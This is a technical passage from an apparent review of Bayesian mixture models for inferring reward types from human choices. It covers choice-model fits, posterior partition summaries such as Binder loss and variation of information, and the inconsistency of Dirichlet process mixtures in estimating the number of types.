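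Krueger and colleagues report the log-likelihood on all the data and the average log-likelihood on a held-out tenth. The last column converts the held-out figure into a typical probability per choice, assuming 358 choices in each tenth; random guessing would give 50%.

| Distribution of tastes | All data | Held-out tenth | Probability per held-out choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same taste for everyone | −1709.8 | −171.9 | 61.9% |
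| Log-normal | −1516.7 | −152.8 | 65.3% |
| Normal | −1511.5 | −152.5 | 65.3% |
| 6 latent classes | −1457.6 | −151.6 | 65.5% |
| 14 latent classes | −1384.2 | −149.1 | 65.9% |
| DP | −1363.1 | −147.8 | 66.2% |

The DP model is best on both measures and needs one fit instead of a search over the number of classes. But most of the gain comes from letting tastes vary at all, since a normal distribution of tastes achieves about 80% of the DP model's improvement over a single taste. The DP model's lead over the 14-class model is only 0.3 percentage points, and Krueger and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between the ten held-out samples.

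The expected number of types reported for the DP model, 44, is what the CRP predicts for 455 people when α is 11.7, so it is not a count of groups in the fitted model.

### Good predictions without real types

The route-choice models with six classes, 14 classes and an expected 44 types all predict between 65% and 67% of choices. A model with normally distributed tastes and no types does almost as well. To predict someone's next choice, a model needs taste vectors close to that person's own, in about the right proportions, whether those vectors represent real groups or points in a continuous range. Kim and colleagues' 42 types and Burda and colleagues' 18 components also describe populations but are not lists of distinct kinds of people.

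Good predictions don't guarantee that the distribution of tastes is right either. Krueger and colleagues calculated how much motorists would pay to avoid an hour in congestion:

| Distribution of tastes | Median motorist | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | €14.60 | €25.10 |
| Log-normal | €17.20 | €106.50 |
| 14 latent classes | €16.90 | €150.20 |
| DP | €11.30 | €66.90 |

The models' estimates at the 90th percentile differ by a factor of six, although their predictions are nearly the same. Each motorist made only about eight choices, enough to show that someone dislikes congestion strongly but not whether they would pay €60 or €150. The normal distribution also implies that about 23% of motorists would pay for a higher risk of delay. The DP and latent-class models instead place a noticeable share of people near zero. Krueger and colleagues interpret them as motorists who ignore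 the risk of delay, which is more plausible than motorists wanting more of it.

A planner deciding whether to build a toll road would need the whole distribution of preferences and should compare the answers from several models. A company may need only a few segments, and Kim and colleagues note that the useful number depends partly on how finely managers can divide the market. But a researcher who claims there are three kinds of motorist needs more evidence than an accurate forecast.

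### Choices that require planning

Some choices affect later ones, as in the decision problems that open this account. Economists call their models of such behaviour structural dynamic models. In a well-known example from 1987, John Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, who ran bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month whether to replace an engine. Waiting saves money now but makes a later breakdown more likely. The value of action a in state s is, up to a constant,

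v(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) log Σ_a′ exp(v(s′, a′))

and the person chooses a with probability proportional to exp(v(s, a)). The log of the sum replaces the maximum in the equation for Q*. Random influences will also affect the person's future choices, and the person takes this into account when planning.

Each taste vector requires a separate solution of this equation, so a smooth distribution of tastes takes a lot of computation. With 100 people, each with a different taste vector, updating all of them takes 100 solutions per sweep, compared with about six for the discrete model with five types. However, opening a new component in the smooth model doesn't require solving the equation, because the sampler only compares taste vectors with normal distributions.

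Economists have therefore mostly used small numbers of types in these models. Keane and Wolpin used four in their 1997 study of young men's careers. In 2011 Arcidiacono and Miller showed how to fit a fixed number of types by expectation-maximization. Their method avoids most of the planning by recovering future values from the probabilities that people choose each action. In the same year Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proposed solving the problem once for each point on a fixed grid of tastes, then estimating only the proportion of people at each point. A grid as large as Train's would take almost three days at one second per plan, although a program could compute the plans in parallel.

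DP priors on tastes seem to be rare in structural dynamic models. The earlier DP choice models that Krueger and colleagues review all concern consumer behaviour, and none appears to involve planning. Norets and Shimizu (2022) use a mixture with an unknown number of components in a dynamic model, but the mixture describes the random influences on each choice, not differences between people.

Imai, Jain and Ching found a way in 2009 to avoid solving the whole problem for every proposed taste vector. Their sampler keeps a record of earlier taste vectors and their approximate value functions, and improves the approximations as it runs. Each iteration has four steps:

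1. Propose a new taste vector.
2. Estimate its future values as a weighted average of the stored value functions, giving more weight to those whose taste vectors are closer to the proposal.
3. Use these estimates on the right-hand side of the equation for v, compute the likelihood, and accept or reject the proposal.
4. Store the proposal together with its updated value function.

Suppose a traveller's proposed reward difference is 1.2 and the program has stored value functions for differences of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. A bell-shaped weighting of width 0.1 gives them weights of about 18%, 81% and 1%. The program then needs only one pass of value iteration, starting from the weighted average. Value iteration from scratch would take 90 passes to reduce the initial error a hundredfold with γ = 0.95, and 459 with γ = 0.99.

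The likelihood depends on the chain's history, as it does when a warm-started solver stops early. But Imai, Jain and Ching prove that their chain still converges to the correct posterior if the number of stored value functions grows and the weighting narrows at suitable rates as the run continues.

The same method could reduce planning in a DP mixture over rewards, and all types could share one record. The small Langevin steps that update existing types stay close to stored rewards, where the average is accurate. Rewards drawn from the base distribution for new types are often far from any stored reward, and with many reward features even a long record has few close neighbours. A program could therefore plan fully only for new types. For the sampler with 100 demonstrators and five types, each sweep would then need about one full plan and five single passes instead of six full plans. However,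 the convergence proof assumes a fixed number of parameters, and in a DP mixture that number changes whenever a type appears or disappears.

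## Summarizing the posterior in one grouping

A sampler returns thousands of partitions, and few of them repeat. Wade and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, drew 10,000 samples for the velocities of 82 galaxies and got 9,636 different partitions, many of which differed in only a few galaxies. An analyst therefore needs to choose one partition to describe and measure how much the others differ from it.

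### Why averaging the types fails

Averaging the rewards of type 1, type 2, and so on across a chain can be misleading because the type numbers are arbitrary. Exchanging them changes neither the prior nor the likelihood, so the fast type can be type 1 for part of the chain and type 2 later. This is label switching. Suppose A and B share a type with an average reward difference of 1.61, C has a type with −1.83, and the two types swap numbers halfway through the run. Types 1 and 2 then both average −0.11, which implies a slight preference for the scenic route that none of the travellers has.

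For a mixture with a fixed number of types, relabelling methods can repair this by permuting the names in each sample to match a reference. In a Dirichlet process mixture, types also appear and disappear. The travellers have three types in 30% of samples and two in nearly all the rest, so the third type has no counterpart in most samples. The sampler of Zuccato and colleagues gives each new type the next unused number. If a type loses its last member and later reappears, it gets a different number, and the output doesn't show that it is the same type.

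The most probable partition does not depend on how the groups are labeled, but visit counts cannot identify it when the chain rarely visits any partition twice. Choosing it also means treating a partition that misplaces one demonstrator as no better than one that misplaces all of them.

### The co-clustering matrix

Whether two people share a type does not depend on the type's name or on how many types there are. The co-clustering matrix records, for each pair of demonstrators, the fraction of samples in which they share one. For the travellers with α = 1, the entries are 0.691 for A and B, 0.002 for A and C, and 0.006 for B and C. The usual procedure has four steps:

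1. Discard the burn-in and compute the matrix from the remaining samples.
2. Choose a loss, which is the cost of reporting one partition when another is true.
3. Search for the partition with the lowest average loss over the samples.
4. Hold that partition fixed and estimate each type's reward.

The first three steps use only the saved assignments, so they need no planning.

### Binder's loss and variation of information

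Binder's loss (1978) counts the pairs of people who are grouped together in one of two partitions but not the other. Its expected value is a sum over pairs. Each pair that the reported partition puts together adds one minus its co-clustering probability, and each pair that it separates adds the probability itself. Grouping A and B together and keeping C separate gives an expected loss of 0.309 + 0.002 + 0.006 = 0.317. Treating all three as separate types gives 0.691 + 0.002 + 0.006 = 0.699.

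Variation of information measures the difference in bits. Let H(c) = −Σ_j (n_j/N) log₂(n_j/N) be the entropy of partition c, and let H(c, ĉ) be the entropy of the finer partition formed by the overlaps between the groups of c and those of ĉ. Then

VI(c, ĉ) = 2H(c, ĉ) − H(c) − H(ĉ)

The variation of information between c and ĉ is the average information needed to name a random person's group in c when their group in ĉ is known, plus the same in the other direction. Suppose one partition of three travellers puts A and B together and C alone, while the other separates all three. A traveller's group in the second partition determines their group in the first. Going from the first to the second takes one bit if the traveller is A or B and none if it is C, so the distance is 2/3 of a bit.

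| Reported partition | Expected Binder loss | Expected variation of information |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together, C apart | 0.317 | 0.211 |
| All three apart | 0.699 | 0.466 |
| B and C together, A apart | 1.687 | 1.124 |
| A and C together, B apart | 1.695 | 1.129 |
| A, B and C together | 2.301 | 1.119 |

Both losses select the same partition, but they differ on which is worst. Binder's loss penalizes a single large group heavily because the group contains so many pairs. Suppose a hundred demonstrators form two types of fifty. Wade and Ghahramani rescale Binder's loss to run from 0 to just under 1, and on that scale the loss is 0.50 for reporting one type and 0.49 for reporting a hundred. Under variation of information, the losses are 1 bit and 5.6 bits, which is much closer to how most people would judge the two groupings.

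The difference matters when types overlap. Wade and Ghahramani simulated points from four overlapping normal groups and fitted a Dirichlet process mixture with a gamma prior on α.

| Observations | Types, Binder's loss | Types, variation of information | Misplaced, Binder's loss | Misplaced, variation of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 400 | 17 | 4 | 31 | 18 |
| 800 | 24 | 4 | 62 | 47 |
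| 1,600 | 41 | 4 | 93 | 49 |

Binder's loss put points near the borders into small groups of their own, and the number of these points grew with more data. But variation of information is not always better. *A Prior for Record Linkage Based on Allelic Partitions* (2020) groups database records that refer to the same person, so the true groups are many and very small. In that setting, variation of information consistently underestimated the number of groups, and Binder's loss did best.

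An analyst can also penalize the two kinds of mistake differently. In the R package *salso*, documented by Dahl, Johnson and colleagues (2026), the penalty is a for wrongly separating two people and 2 − a for wrongly grouping them, for any a between 0 and 2. Under Binder's loss, A and B stay together unless the penalty for wrongly grouping them is more than 2.2 times the penalty for wrongly separating them. A ratio above 2.2 could be reasonable for someone who plans to imitate each type and would rather have too many policies than blend two different ones.

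### Searching for the best partition

The third step relies on a search, which in its simplest version considers only the partitions that the chain visited. Wade and Ghahramani instead move from one partition to nearby ones that split or merge groups, and in almost all their examples the chain had never sampled the best partition.

Dahl, Johnson and Müller published a search algorithm called SALSO in 2022. It places people one at a time, in random order, each in whichever existing or new group gives the lowest expected loss so far. It then sweeps through everyone, moving one person at a time, until no single move lowers the loss. To escape local optima, it dissolves a whole group and reassigns its members, and undoes the change if the loss has not fallen. By default, the package repeats all this from 16 starts, keeps the best result, and reports no more groups than the largest number in any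 posterior sample.

A common shortcut replaces expected variation of information with a lower bound that depends only on the co-clustering matrix. This moves the average inside a logarithm, which makes grouping travellers together look better than it is. When C clearly differs from A and B, the exact loss puts A and B together if they share a type with probability above 50%, while the bound does so at any probability above 41%. Under the mixture of finite mixtures prior with a mean of ten types, that probability is 42%, so the exact loss gives three types of traveller and the bound gives two. Dahl and colleagues generally advise against the bound.

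### How much the summary changes the count

Chaumeny and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of these summaries. They simulated 50 two-dimensional data sets per setting from four normal groups that held 44%, 30%, 25% and 1% of the data. They fitted Dirichlet process mixtures and mixtures of finite mixtures, took 3,800 samples per fit from four chains of a split-merge sampler, and counted the groups in each summary. All their variation of information results use the lower bound.

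With 500 points the posterior was mostly concentrated on four types, but some summaries still reported far too many. With 10,000 points the Dirichlet process posterior often favoured more than four. Variation of information still gave four in all 50 data sets, as did an older method that treats one minus the co-clustering probability as a distance and merges groups until the remaining ones are at least 0.99 apart. Choosing the best of the sampled partitions tended to reproduce the posterior's extra types. In one example, a loss based on the adjusted Rand index gave 161 types when optimized with average-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance.

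The successful summaries probably worked because the surplus types were small and had different members in different samples, so they had little effect on the co-clustering matrix. A wrong model produces errors that are more consistent across samples. When Chaumeny and colleagues assumed that the two measurements were uncorrelated within each group, which was false for one of the four, variation of information gave seven types in most data sets under both priors. The model used about four components to cover the correlated group in sample after sample.

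The same pattern appeared in gene activity from 3,005 mouse cells of seven known types. The table shows the number of types for a model that allows correlations and one that does not, with average-linkage clustering for all three losses.

| Summary | Finite mixtures, correlated | Dirichlet process, correlated | Finite mixtures, uncorrelated | Dirichlet process, uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
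| Most probable number in the posterior | 8 | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| Variation of information | 9 | 8 | 14 | 15 |
| Adjusted Rand loss | 25 | 29 | 33 | 32 |
| Binder's loss | 30 | 36 | 59 | 55 |

The choice of loss mattered more here than the choice of prior. But the adjusted Rand index against the known cell types was between 0.33 and 0.38 for every entry in the last three rows, because a few dozen tiny extra groups barely affect it. A good score on that index is therefore poor evidence that a method found the right number of types. Chaumeny and colleagues also note that newer searches, which reach a lower loss, seem to estimate the number of groups less well. This is a problem for the decision-theoretic argument, and suggests that variation of information succeeded partly because of the bound and the restricted search.

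Another option is to merge small surplus types within each sample before summarizing, using an algorithm by Guha and colleagues. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extends the algorithm from the Dirichlet process to other priors. Using the algorithm requires knowing how fast the posterior narrows as data accumulate, which depends on the model. Guha and colleagues supply that rate for normal mixtures, but there seems to be no equivalent for planning-based likelihoods.

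### Estimating rewards for the chosen types

Fixing the partition keeps the type labels the same across samples, so an analyst can average each type's reward. One way to do this is to run the sampler again with the assignments fixed, updating only the rewards. For A and B, this gives a reward difference of 1.61 with a standard deviation of 0.58.

The other way reuses the original samples. For a chosen type with members S, *Bayesian local clustering of functional data via semi-Markovian random partitions* (2025) takes the parameters of the type each member belonged to in each sample, then averages them over all members and samples. Zuccato and colleagues also treat these values as draws from the type's posterior and compute intervals from them. For A and B, this gives a mean of 1.57 and a standard deviation of 0.69. The spread is larger because A and B had separate rewards in 30% of samples,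 and the intervals reflect that uncertainty. The first estimate describes only what A and B want if they share a reward.

### Comparing types by what they do

Points from normal groups have a mean that one can read directly. A reward function has no such reading, because different reward functions can imply the same behaviour. Take any function Φ of the state and define

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

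Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that changes of this form leave the best policies unchanged. These changes also leave the Boltzmann likelihood unchanged, because the new optimal values are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action's value in a state shifts by the same amount, which cancels when the likelihood is normalized over actions.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and Φ is 10 at one road junction and 0 elsewhere. R′ then adds 9 to R for any action that leads to the junction from another state and subtracts 10 for any action that leaves it. R and R′ appear to describe two drivers with different preferences, one of whom likes junctions, but both give the recorded journeys the same probabilities. This can happen only if the reward features can express both functions, and a model with a handful of features may not be able to.

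Conversely, a small difference in reward can change a policy completely if it changes which of two routes is better. So an analyst should compare types by behaviour, in two ways. The first is to compute each type's action probabilities and average the differences over the states the demonstrators visited. The second is to compute how much value each type loses by following the other's best policy. Dividing each loss by the gap between the best and worst policies for that reward removes the arbitrary units. For K types, this requires solving K planning problems and evaluating one policy for each ordered pair, which takes little computation compared with sampling.

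If A and B have separate rewards, their average reward differences are 1.83 and 1.22. The best policy for both is always to take the fast route, so neither loses anything by adopting the other's. By contrast, A loses the maximum, 1.83 per journey, by adopting C's best policy. A and B's Boltzmann probabilities still differ, at 0.83 and 0.75. Someone who wants to plan routes for A and B can treat them as one type, but someone studying how firmly people hold a preference may not want to. The two types of Choi and Kim's enemy killer, which have similar coin counts, are a comparable case.

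Averaging the rewards within a type is safer for choosing a policy than for interpreting the average's weights as preferences. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the average reward minimizes expected value loss. But in their four-state example, the average would put a moderate reward at all three candidate states, which may be a poor description of what anyone wants.

Types that match in the recorded setting can also differ in another. If roadworks diverted the road to the junction, R′ would still assign a reward of 9 to taking it, but R would not. An analyst who plans to use the rewards in a new setting should repeat the comparison there.

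### What to report beside the partition

Wade and Ghahramani propose a credible ball to express uncertainty about the chosen partition. It is the smallest ball around that partition that contains 95% of the samples. They describe it by reporting the partitions farthest from the chosen one among those with the fewest types, among those with the most types, and overall. For the galaxies, the partition chosen using variation of information had three groups, but the 95% ball included partitions with as few as two groups and as many as fifteen. A heat map of the co-clustering matrix made the grouping look much more certain. For the travellers, the ball has radius 2/3 and contains two partitions, the chosen one and the one with three separate types, which together have 99.3% of the probability.

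Many papers give only the chosen partition and the matrix, as *A Generalized Bayesian Approach to Clustering with Dimension Reduction* (2026) does. The matrix is worth printing, with people ordered by type, because it shows whose types are uncertain. The posterior distribution of the number of types should appear beside it, because the chosen partition may not have the most probable number. For the travellers, the posterior probability is 0.1% for one type, 69.5% for two and 30.3% for three.

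Sometimes the analyst is sure about only part of the grouping. *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (2025) searches for a grouping of only some people that has at least a chosen posterior probability, favouring groupings that include more people. For the travellers, a 90% threshold leaves out B and places A and C in different types, with probability 99.8%. When the posterior has several distinct peaks, *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) divides the samples among several representative groupings. Here that would mean reporting two groupings, with weights of about 69% and 30%.

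A reader also needs to know the loss, the search method, and the prior with its α, because each can change the number of types. With α = 5 instead of 1, both losses would give three types of traveller from the same thirty choices.

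## Checking the type count as data accumulate

An analyst can gather more data on reward types by increasing N, the number of demonstrators, or T, which is now the number of choices recorded for each demonstrator. The type count can keep rising as either number grows. The extra types that appear as N grows can be spurious, while those that appear as T grows usually reflect real differences between people, though these may be too small to matter.

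### More demonstrators with a fixed α

A method is consistent for the number of types if the posterior probability of the true number tends to 1 as N grows. Dirichlet process mixtures with a fixed α are not consistent. In *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) drew data from a single standard normal distribution, so the true number of types was one. They fitted a mixture of normal types with the correct standard deviation and unknown means. A short argument shows that, when α = 1, the posterior probability of one type cannot exceed 0.74 in the long run, and a longer argument shows that it tends to 0.

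The reason is that there are many ways to split off a few demonstrators. Suppose N demonstrators all share a reward. Under the Chinese restaurant process, splitting off one particular demonstrator is α/(N − 1) times as probable as keeping everyone together. But any of the N could be the one split off, so the total prior odds of splitting off one demonstrator are αN/(N − 1), or about α however large N is. The odds are about α/2 for splitting off a pair and about α/3 for a group of three.

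The behaviour doesn't rule these splits out. When N is large, the model knows the shared reward R accurately. Moving a person with record x to a new type then multiplies the probability of the data by m(x)/P(x | R), where m(x) is the probability of the record averaged over the base distribution. For most people this ratio is below 1, but for a few unusual people it is far above 1. Its average over people who hold reward R is

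Σ_x P(x | R) × m(x)/P(x | R) = Σ_x m(x) = 1

The same holds for pairs and larger groups. As N grows, the posterior odds of some split into two types therefore eventually exceed every partial sum of α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), and these sums have no upper limit.

Suppose 100 travellers all choose the fast route with probability 0.85 and make ten journeys each. A typical set of records has 20 travellers with ten fast choices, 35 with nine, 27 with eight, 13 with seven, four with six and one with five. With α = 1, the posterior odds of setting one traveller apart, against a single type, are 0.58, and the odds of setting two apart are 0.25. These splits alone keep the probability of a single type, the correct answer, below 55%. The odds of 0.58 are well below their limit of 1 because much of the average that gives this limit comes from travellers so unusual that a sample of 100 is unlikely to include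 any.

In a second paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components* (2013), Miller and Harrison trace the problem to the type sizes that the prior favors, rather than to the growth of the expected type count with N. If 100 people fall into exactly two types, a Dirichlet process puts a prior probability of 19.5% on a split of 99 and 1, and 45% on the smaller type having five members or fewer.

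The second paper proves the general result that if the data come from a finite mixture with t types, the posterior probability that K = t does not tend to 1 under a Dirichlet process or a Pitman–Yor process with fixed parameters. Its main example is the use of Dirichlet process software to count animal populations from genetic samples, such as those of 216 impalas from two subspecies. Officials may rely on such counts when making conservation policy.

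### Whether reward likelihoods meet the conditions

The theorem covers normal, exponential, gamma and log-normal types with conjugate priors, and essentially all discrete families. If there are finitely many possible records and each has positive probability under the prior, the theorem holds whatever process produced the data.

Most reward models appear to meet the condition. A decision problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many possible records of a given length, and the Boltzmann likelihood gives every action some probability under any finite reward. Rankings of a fixed list of options meet it for the same reason. The case of continuous actions, such as steering angles, is less clear. The simplest version of the condition requires one upper limit on the probability density for all rewards, but a large enough reward can concentrate behaviour so tightly that the density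 exceeds any limit.

A finite mixture with too many types has the same problem. Alamichel and colleagues extend the theorem to mixtures with a fixed number J of types and a Dirichlet prior with parameter α/J, for any true number below J. Rousseau and Mengersen showed earlier that the total proportion of the surplus types tends to 0 if the Dirichlet parameter is less than half the number of unknowns per type. For rewards with six features, that means a parameter below 3. But a surplus type can still have a member or two, and so still adds to K.

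### Putting a prior on α

With α fixed, the odds of an extra type include the same factor of α at every sample size. A prior on α replaces this factor with the average of α given the current number of types. For a given number of types, that average falls as N grows, because a large population with few types is evidence for a small α. With an exponential prior of mean 1, the average is 0.17 for 100 people and 0.095 for 10,000 when everyone belongs to one type. In the example with 100 identical travellers, replacing the fixed α with this prior lowers the combined odds of setting one or two people apart from 0.83 to 0.14.

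Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, prove that this can restore consistency. Their main theorem needs several conditions:

- The model must have the correct form for the distribution within each type.
- That distribution must have a fixed shape that takes values only in a bounded interval, such as a uniform or truncated normal distribution.
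- The true types must be so far apart that their intervals do not overlap.
- The prior on α must behave like a power of α near 0 and have light tails.

A uniform prior on α from 0 to any upper limit meets the last condition. A gamma prior meets it only if its rate is high enough. In one example with a single uniform type, the proof requires a rate of at least 38. With an exponential prior at that rate, α has mean 1/38 and the expected number of types among 100 people is only about 1.1. Consistency may not require a rate that high, but the proof does not cover the exponential prior with mean 1 that analysts often use.

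Boltzmann records do not meet the separation condition, since any traveller can produce any record, and it is unclear whether the theorem could be extended to them. The average of α falls only as 1/log N, while the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … over all possible splits grows like log N. If the splits kept their full weight, the two would roughly cancel. A prior on α is still better than a fixed value, but it is not guaranteed to give the right number of reward types in the long run.

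### Putting a prior on the number of types

A mixture of finite mixtures gives a consistent estimate of the number of types if the model is right and the data can identify the types, a result that Alamichel and colleagues credit to Nobile's 1994 thesis. *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling* (Guha, Ho and Nguyen, 2019) shows that the model's estimates of the types' parameters also converge at nearly the best possible rate.

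The improvement comes from the prior on sizes. With β = 1, a split of 100 people into two types is as likely to be 50 and 50 as 99 and 1 in a given order, so the prior no longer favours lopsided splits. For the 100 identical travellers, with the geometric prior of mean 10 used earlier, the odds of setting one person apart are 0.011 instead of 0.58, and the odds of setting two apart are 0.009 instead of 0.25.

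Short records limit how many types can be identified, as short rankings do. When people repeat a single choice between two options, a population of t types can be distinguished from every other population only if each person makes at least 2t choices. Ten journeys per person are therefore enough for up to five types. If there were six, recording more people would never settle whether there were six or seven. Only longer records or more varied choices would help.

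The assumption that the model is right matters even more, because a mixture of finite mixtures can also add types without limit when the assumed likelihood is wrong.

### Merging and truncating posterior samples

Guha and colleagues' merge-truncate-merge algorithm removes surplus types from a Dirichlet process mixture. If the model is right, it recovers the true number of types as N grows. It needs one posterior sample of the types and their proportions, and a distance ω that reflects how close the posterior is to the truth at the current sample size.

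1. Visit the types in random order, with common types likely to come first. Merge each type into an earlier one if the two are within ω of each other.
2. Rank the remaining types by proportion. Set aside any type whose proportion is below a cut-off that depends on ω, and any type that is too small for its distance from a larger one.
3. Add the proportion of each type set aside to the nearest type that remains, and count the remaining types.

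The method works because, when the posterior is close to the truth, each surplus type must either be near a real type or have very little weight. Alamichel and colleagues extend the method to finite mixtures with too many types and to Pitman–Yor mixtures. Their proof for the Pitman–Yor process covers types that differ in one bounded location parameter and share a known spread.

The weak point is ω, which for normal types shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N), with an unknown constant. Since 1/√(log N) falls only from 0.47 at N = 100 to 0.33 at N = 10,000, the cut-offs hardly tighten as data accumulate. With a planning-based likelihood, an analyst would have to choose ω by judgement. When A and B have separate types, their average reward differences are 1.83 and 1.22, so any ω above 0.61 would merge them. As when comparing types, the analyst would also do better to measure distances between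 policies than between rewards.

### When predictions converge and the count does not

A mixture model can predict accurately and still get the number of types wrong. Under standard conditions, Dirichlet process mixtures learn the overall distribution of the data. They also learn the types and their proportions, in the sense that surplus types become negligible. An extra type with one member in 10,000 has almost no effect on these estimates, but it still adds one to the count.

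The 100 travellers show this even at a small scale. The model predicts that the next traveller will choose the fast route with probability 0.847, whether all 100 share a type or the traveller with only five fast choices has a separate one. Guha and colleagues conclude more generally that no single mixture model can be best at both describing a population's overall behaviour and identifying its parts. They recommend a prior on the number of types when that number is small and of interest, and nonparametric mixtures when it is large or has no particular meaning.

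In finite samples the damage to the count may also be modest, as the simulations of Chaumeny and colleagues suggest.

### More behaviour from each demonstrator

Now keep the demonstrators fixed and record more journeys by each. As the discussion of choice models noted, A and B eventually get separate types if they continue to choose the fast route 90% and 80% of the time. The logarithm of the factor in favour of separate types is approximately

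0.0199 T − ½ log(T/1.42)

The first term, the evidence that the two behave differently, grows in proportion to T, while the second, the penalty for an extra reward, grows only logarithmically. Any difference in behaviour, however small, makes the first term positive, so the evidence eventually outweighs the penalty.

The table shows how many journeys each person must make before the data favour separate types, if their observed frequencies match their true chances.

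| Chances of choosing fast | Evidence is even | Evidence is 100 to 1 for separate types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 110 | 370 |
| 0.87 and 0.83 | 1,030 | 2,650 |
| 0.86 and 0.84 | 5,150 | 11,500 |

Given enough data, the model assigns travellers with chances of 0.86 and 0.84 to different types, though few people would. A smaller α only delays this. With α = 0.01 instead of 1, the prior odds against separate types are 100 to 1, so the last column gives the number of journeys at which the posterior is evenly divided between one type and two. A prior on α or on the number of types doesn't prevent the split either, because its contribution doesn't grow with the number of journeys when N is fixed.

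Evidence that two people share a reward grows much more slowly than evidence that their rewards differ. For two travellers who both choose the fast option 85% of the time, the Bayes factor in favour of a shared type is about 8 after 100 journeys each and 79 after 10,000.

In problems with several steps, the evidence for separating two reward types grows with the difference between their policies in the states that the demonstrators visit. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour in those states never separate, however long the records are. When the discrete model ends with one type per person, those types are correct, unlike the surplus types that appear as N grows. However, the analyst learns little about groups from a list of N types.

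### When the number of unknowns also grows

The calculation for A and B assumes that a type has a fixed number of unknowns, but some data add new unknowns along with new observations. Chandra, Canale and Dunson (2020), in *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Bayesian Model-based Clustering*, fix the number of people and let the number of measurements per person grow. They show that the posterior can then put all its probability on a single group or on a separate group for everyone, whatever the true grouping. Which of the two happens depends on the model for each group and its base distribution, and is the same for any prior that allows every partition, including a mixture of finite mixtures.

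Chandra and colleagues prove that both extremes can occur with normal groups. If each group has its own covariance matrix, everybody ends up in one group. With 100 measurements per person, each matrix has 5,050 unknowns, and the penalty for an extra group outweighs any evidence for it. If all groups share one covariance matrix, everybody ends up alone. These groupings come from the exact posterior, so running the sampler longer would not help, although other researchers had suspected slow samplers when they saw such results. Chandra and colleagues also stress that their result is unrelated to the theorems about growing N.

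*Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) reports a similar result for yes-or-no data in which every question has its own probability. Its example is a single group whose members answer every question by a fair coin toss. If two people from such a group each answer the same 100 questions once, and the prior for each probability is uniform, then, as with single journeys, each agreement favours a shared type by 4 to 3 and each disagreement favours separate types by 3 to 2. With 50 agreements and 50 disagreements, the data favour separate types by about 360 to 1, although both people are of the same type. In this model, two people tend to share a type only if they agree on more than about 58% of the questions.

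A reward model can have the same problem if it has a separate unknown for every state and people visit most states only once. A reward with six features is much safer because it has six unknowns per type at any T. To avoid the problem, both papers propose similar methods that summarize each person by a few hidden traits and group people by those traits. As measurements accumulate, the grouping settles on the one an analyst would get by knowing the traits exactly.

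The smooth choice model in economics has this structure, with a person's tastes as the hidden traits, so it can keep A and B in one group no matter how many journeys they make.

### A routine for checking the count

Refitting the model to parts of the data gives a good indication of whether K would change with more data, which a single fit cannot show. The analyst should keep α and the base distribution the same throughout, except when varying them on purpose.

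1. **Vary N.** Fit several random subsets of, say, 25 and 50 demonstrators, then all 100, and plot K against N. With α = 1, the prior expectation is 3.8, 4.5 and 5.2 types, a rise of about 0.7 per doubling. If the posterior count rises at about this rate, and the new types have one or two members each, the prior is probably responsible. A rare but real type also appears only when N is large, so the analyst should look at the members of a new type before dismissing it.

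2. **Vary T.** Keep all the demonstrators but use only a quarter of each person's trajectories, then half, then all. A count that levels off suggests distinct groups, at least at the level of detail the data can show. If it keeps rising towards N, people probably vary continuously, and a smooth model would describe them better. A random selection of trajectories is safer than the earliest ones, because people may change as they learn the task.

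3. **Vary α.** Refit with α five times smaller and five times larger. For the travellers, the analyst could then report C's separate type as a finding and leave open whether A and B share one.

4. **Change the prior.** Fit a mixture of finite mixtures with the same base distribution. Small types that disappear under this prior are doubtful, while large types that survive do not depend on the Dirichlet process. Agreement between the two priors is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the same likelihood and a mistake there affects both.

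5. **Predict held-out behaviour.** Set aside some of each person's trajectories, fit the model to the rest, and compare the probability that different groupings give to the trajectories set aside.

The last check tests whether a type improves predictions, so it is the hardest for a spurious type to pass. Suppose travellers A, B and C have true chances of choosing fast of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the analyst has fitted their first ten journeys. Each time all three make another journey, the model that separates C from A and B improves on the single-type model's predictions by a factor of about 2.3 on average, so a few more journeys would be enough to decide between the two models. Giving A and B separate types as well improves the predictions by a factor of only 1.002 each time they both make another journey, so several hundred more journeys would barely show a difference.

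## False types from a wrong model of human error

All five checks assume that the Boltzmann likelihood describes people's mistakes correctly. If it doesn't, the mixture can still fit the behaviour by adding types, and a type that is really a pattern of error may pass the checks. People tend to repeat their errors, so such a type can even improve predictions of held-out journeys.

### One reward and two levels of reliability

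From behaviour, an analyst can infer only the product of a person's reliability η and their reward. If the analyst gives everyone the same η, two people with the same reward but different reliability will appear to have different rewards.

Suppose travellers E and F both have a reward difference of 1 in favour of the fast route, but E has η = 3 and F has η = 0.5. E chooses the fast route with probability 0.95 and F with probability 0.62, so in 40 journeys each, E chooses it about 38 times and F about 25 times. An analyst who fixes η at 1 for both finds best-fitting reward differences of 2.94 for E and 0.51 for F. Under the usual logistic prior, the 80 choices are 156 times as probable with separate rewards as with a shared one. With α = 1, the posterior probability of two types is 99.4%, even though E and F have the same reward.

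If the analyst used the correct η for each traveller, the same choices would favour a shared reward by about 3 to 1. More journeys don't correct the mistake, because each time E and F both make another journey, the two-type model predicts the pair of choices better than the one-type model by a factor of about 1.2. The false type therefore passes the held-out test easily.

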